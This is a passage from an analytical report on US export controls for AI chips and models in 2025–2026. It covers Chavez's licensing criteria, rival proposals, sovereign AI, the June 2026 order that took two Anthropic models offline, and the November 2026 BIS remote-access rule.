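Chavez's criteria are weak because they have no weights or thresholds. The tiers gave officials great discretion over where to put a country, but after that a company could calculate how many chips it was allowed, whereas under Chavez's system it would have to ask. He wants the criteria to be transparent, which would give officials less freedom because they would have to explain refusals. But they could still explain almost any decision by stressing one criterion over another.

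In 2026 BIS promoted the UAE to country group A:5, which also includes longstanding NATO allies, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that this status "sits oddly" because the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control groups listed in the same table. Membership in those groups is one of the few objective signs of institutional capacity. BIS relied instead on the military partnership and Emirati promises, as Chavez's first criterion would also have allowed. Individual Emirati companies must now pass a case-by-case assessment of American security interests and their own compliance record. This assessment resembles Chavez's criteria, but it produced license-free access with no limit on scale.

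Moving quickly makes the problem worse. Chavez repeatedly warns that Chinese suppliers will not wait for Washington, and he would start with basic safeguards and add better ones later. But drift is a danger because oversight weakens once a site is running. Washington could still insist on stronger safeguards before releasing the next year's chips only if it had kept the power to withhold the chips.

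More staff would ease the conflict, as he says, but the government can also decide faster by consulting fewer people. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can all review an ordinary license. Under the July 2026 rule, the commerce secretary decides on new Emirati applicants within 30 days, after consulting only the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that month that the head of BIS considered its enforcement understaffed.

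The VEU program is a weak basis for Chavez's alternative. He found no Gulf operator with VEU status, and under the older version of the program he found approved companies only in China and India. He thought the requirements might be too strict, or that governments might prefer to negotiate special deals for important projects. If the requirements are too strict, making VEU status compulsory would stop projects until BIS relaxed the requirements, and Chavez does not say which ones it could safely drop. If special deals were easier to get, making VEU status compulsory would work only if Washington stopped offering them, and it made one in the UAE. The data center version of the program was only a year old when he wrote, so its lack of users does not prove it cannot work, but nobody had shown that it could handle a site the size of Stargate.

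### Carnegie's reformed tiers and the CNAS compute report

Five days before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued for keeping and repairing the tiers. The favored group would grow to include all EU countries, Israel and Switzerland, and other countries would be told they could move up. India would get a larger cap. American cloud companies could distribute the chips they hold abroad without the 7 percent limit for each country. But the license-free allowance in the middle group would fall from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy the full amount through each. The allowance would then double annually for three years.

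Carnegie's proposal addresses Chavez's complaint about excluded allies while requiring much less work from BIS. Carnegie argues against individual deals mainly because Washington lacks the staff for dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. Chavez also worries about staffing, but his standard agreement solves only part of the problem, because officials would still have to judge uses, institutions and sites. He gives no size below which a buyer can skip the process, and a working system would need one. Chavez has the better case with allies on transparency, because Carnegie would leave the exact terms of promotion vague to preserve American bargaining power, and countries like Poland wouldn't know what promotion requires.

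CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), published that July by one of Chavez's own think tanks, is closer to his view. It also supports the Gulf partnerships, with safeguards, and supports promoting American technology abroad. Chavez thanked CNAS colleagues for their help with his paper, so this agreement is not independent support. CNAS is firmer about the final goal. It would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, supply other partners with less powerful computing, and ensure that the Gulf states never overtake the United States. Chavez would limit some partners' exposure to frontier capabilities, but he treats size mainly as a reason for closer supervision. A well-supervised frontier training site in Abu Dhabi could therefore be acceptable to him but not to CNAS.

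## New controls and the demand for predictable access, 2026

In 2025 Chavez wrote mostly about which partners should get American AI technology, but in 2026 he turned to whether they could count on keeping it. That February, as governments gathered in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, Chavez (2026) pointed out in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the White House had started offering to help other countries build "sovereign AI," even though many of them wanted it in order to depend less on the United States.

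The term has no agreed definition. Chavez uses it for a government's effort to bring AI models, computing infrastructure and data under domestic control. Governments' motives include keeping sensitive data under their own law, supporting local languages and building up local industry. Many also fear that a foreign supplier, or its government, will cut them off.

### What Washington offers and leaves out

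The White House makes this offer mainly through the American AI Exports Program. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it, and the department launched it on March 16, 2026, according to Fudan University. Groups of American companies put together packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. If Commerce approves a package, American diplomats promote it abroad, and it may get priority for government loans and guarantees. Most American AI exports don't go through the program.

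Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the packages would let countries develop sovereign AI "with American technology." Chavez describes this as sovereignty at the deployment layer. The buyer decides how to configure the system and which rules govern its use, but the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure still come from the United States or remain under its control.

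When Chavez wrote, OSTP had not promised that access would continue if export policy changed, and it had not offered buyers a right to keep operating or switch suppliers after a break with Washington. A health ministry could choose every setting of its American system and still lose the model overnight. OSTP also had not said whether a package could include Chinese models or whether the data would stay in the buyer's country.

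American companies had told the Commerce Department about the same fear of being cut off. In Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports*, Chavez reviewed their filings. Microsoft, his former employer, asked for "clear U.S. commitments not to invoke any 'kill switch' against trusted partners." AMD wanted foreign buyers to be able to own their systems. Google mostly warned that governments were using sovereignty rules to shut out American suppliers. Chavez noticed that the companies' views tended to follow their business models, with hardware makers the most enthusiastic about customers running their own systems. His survey was informal and looked only for companies he expected to mention sovereignty, but it is useful evidence that customers were raising the risk of a cutoff with their suppliers.

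### India and the count of sovereign AI projects

Chavez's main example is India. Its government allocates subsidized computing power across several providers, runs a controlled platform for national datasets, and funds Indian-language models from BharatGen and Sarvam AI. India has taken control of the parts it can build or manage itself but keeps buying the rest, and the chips and much of the software are still American.

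Chavez doubted that the exports program would add much in India, because American cloud companies were already expanding there without it. Official packages could even slow ordinary deals by making it seem that those deals also needed Washington's approval. He thought the program would do more in poorer countries where Chinese companies offer cheap, ready-made systems. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, likewise warned against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

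Chavez counted government-backed sovereign AI projects to show that India was part of a trend. He found about 40 in roughly 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. The average rose from about 1.3 to about 2.5 projects per country, so the growth came both from new countries and from governments starting more projects.

The count shows that government interest spread quickly, but not how much of the growth American policy caused. The period includes the Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and Trump's tariffs, but also a worldwide rush to invest in AI that would have produced new projects under any president. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since CNAS was preparing an index of these projects. The count also gives a small language model the same weight as a national computing program, and a project that uses large numbers of Nvidia chips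 may increase a country's dependence on the United States. Testing Chavez's explanation would require knowing whether countries in disputes with Washington started more projects than similar countries without such disputes, and whether those projects replaced American suppliers.

### The March draft

On March 5, 2026, Bloomberg reported that US officials had drafted new worldwide licensing rules for AI chips. Foreign buyers would need American licenses, and the decision would depend on how much computing power a company wanted. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) called the draft "diffusion 2.0." Chavez wrote in his March 6 newsletter, "Which Gulf models and for whom?", that the rules would require American approval for "essentially every export of AI chips worldwide." Reletter reproduces the newsletter's opening lines, which include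 this passage.

The government withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University. The exports program opened 11 days after the Bloomberg report. A foreign buyer following the news that month would have seen Washington consider requiring a license for nearly every AI chip, then set up an office to sell them.

### The order to Anthropic

The US government showed in June how suddenly it could withdraw access to AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the models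 stayed offline for 18 days, until about June 30.

Chris McGuire, speaking on ChinaTalk, described the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that certain exports need a license. He said it covered remote access as well as the export of the models. The June order cut off foreign users everywhere, including in allied countries, whereas the 2025 control on model weights had a published threshold, favored close allies and did not restrict online use. The order reportedly applied even to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been evaluating the models.

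The order was also hard to reconcile with BIS's own reading of the law. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it does not receive an export. A customer who had studied the published rules would have had little reason to expect the order.

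### Managed interdependence

Chavez responded in late June, while the models were still offline, with *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, published in Consensus Drift. He argued that three parts of the government were working from different ideas of sovereignty. OSTP told countries to adopt American technology and run it under their own rules. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap, arguing that most countries that tried to own everything would end up with small, costly copies of last year's technology. He wanted them to innovate within coalitions such as Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. Commerce published no theory, but its order showed that foreign use of the best American models depended on decisions in Washington.

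Chavez agreed with Helberg that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for almost every country. But he thought Helberg was applying a lesson about startups to governments, which may build unprofitable infrastructure to gain legal control, bargaining power or a fallback in a crisis. Neither Helberg nor Kratsios had explained why a partner should trust that access would last.

His alternative is "managed interdependence." Washington would accept a friendly country's wish for control over its AI as legitimate. Partners would pool their capabilities and help build the shared technology rather than only buy finished American systems. The United States would offer assurance, meaning commitments on access and licensing that partners could expect to survive elections and political disputes. "An assurance is not a guarantee," he added, because Washington should be able to stop supplying a country that becomes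 an adversary or uses the technology against American interests.

A reader commenting under the essay doubted that anyone could build such an assurance, because partners would notice the exception and protect themselves by relying on several suppliers. Chavez had admitted in a footnote that he did not know how allies would react to it. The objection is serious because the government that gives the assurance also decides when the exception applies.

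### What could bind Washington

In the Lawfare article, Chavez had already named some possible terms: clearer rules on when the United States may disrupt or suspend access, and practical rights to leave and take one's systems elsewhere. He did not propose a notice period, a way to settle disputes, or a penalty for breaking the terms, and their value depends on such details.

Suppose a Polish hospital group had built its records system on Fable 5. A presidential promise of continued access would have given it little protection on June 12, since the same president's Commerce Department issued the order. A contract with Anthropic could not have required the company to break export law, but it could have provided for refunds and help switching to another system. A rule requiring 30 days' notice would have given the hospitals time to switch, unless Commerce declared an emergency. Congress could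 make the notice period harder to abandon by writing it into law, but lawmakers would almost certainly include an exception for national security.

Terms like these could still have made the June order less damaging. Commerce might have had to give written reasons, renew the order after two weeks or let it lapse, and exempt allied governments' safety testers. Such terms would protect partners fairly well against haste and routine policy changes, but not against a government determined to cut them off.

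Exit rights are more dependable because they don't rely on the US government keeping its promises. If the hospitals had kept their data in a portable format and a tested backup model on their own servers, they could have switched that afternoon. They would have kept the backup even if access to the best model was revoked, but it would probably have been weaker, because handing over a frontier model's weights would create the theft risk that the 2025 control was meant to prevent.

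Chavez also suggests that countries can gain security by making things the United States needs. A partner that supplies essential equipment can respond to a US cutoff by withholding that equipment, which gives both sides a reason to avoid cutoffs. This would constrain Washington more than a promise would, but few countries have anything scarce to withhold, and Chavez concedes that not every partner can do this.

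None of these terms would settle the question of American access to foreign data. Under the CLOUD Act, a US court can compel a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds limits what the company can produce. Chavez thinks a local operator is the strongest protection for the most sensitive work, but using one would mean less business for American cloud companies.

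### The case for keeping the power to cut off access

There is a good argument for giving partners less certainty than Chavez wants. Once a data center has its chips, Washington's main leverage over it, as in the Gulf, is the threat to withhold the next shipment or model. Officials can't list every misuse in advance, and a dishonest buyer could use a precise list to see what it could get away with. New risks can also appear after a model is on sale. The ChinaTalk discussion of the June order mentions the discovery of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Assessments of the 2025 Gulf deals treated this leverage as an asset. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins (2025) asked whether Trump had used America's "considerable leverage around AI" to minimize risk.

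The United States can also tolerate some resentment from its partners as long as they have no better supplier. Chavez partly accepts this when he urges Washington to act before China offers "a truly competitive AI stack." If China is years away from offering one, the United States loses little by waiting.

A threat to cut off supply changes a partner's behavior only if the partner believes that good behavior will keep the supply open. The June order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute without asking Britain to change anything, so it gained the United States no leverage there. Chavez suspected that Commerce's main aim may have been to get Anthropic to take the models offline. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If officials use the controls that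 way, foreign customers can lose access over a quarrel between Washington and an American company, and can do nothing to prevent it. The leverage argument justifies stopping shipments to a buyer that diverts chips to China, but it is a much weaker justification for the June order.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS addressed chips again in November. It had reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they still needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But a subsidiary could rent the same chips from a data center in Malaysia, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

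The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts this kind of rental. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H100s. Operators have to add up the capacity of linked sites, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

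The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The imaginary Brazilian cloud company that could order 20,000 H100s freely after May 2025 now needs a license again, while an American competitor can fill a data center in São Paulo without one. That leaves Brazil more dependent on American operators, and sovereign AI projects are supposed to reduce that dependence.

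Chavez does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule. Judged by his idea of assurance, it improves on the June order in some ways. BIS published the text and the threshold, invited comments until January 19, 2027, and gave data centers already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get a license. But those operators set up their businesses when BIS did not treat such rentals as exports. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions or a lower export control status on countries that tolerate evasion.

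Foreign governments may not know whom to negotiate with. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

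Singapore's government replied that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws. It was asking American officials for details, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expected the restrictions to damage reputations and slow the region's AI plans, though the article also presents the restrictions as a chance to tighten local oversight.

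BIS also used the November rule to repeal the Diffusion Rule formally, including its control on model weights, 18 months after announcing the withdrawal.
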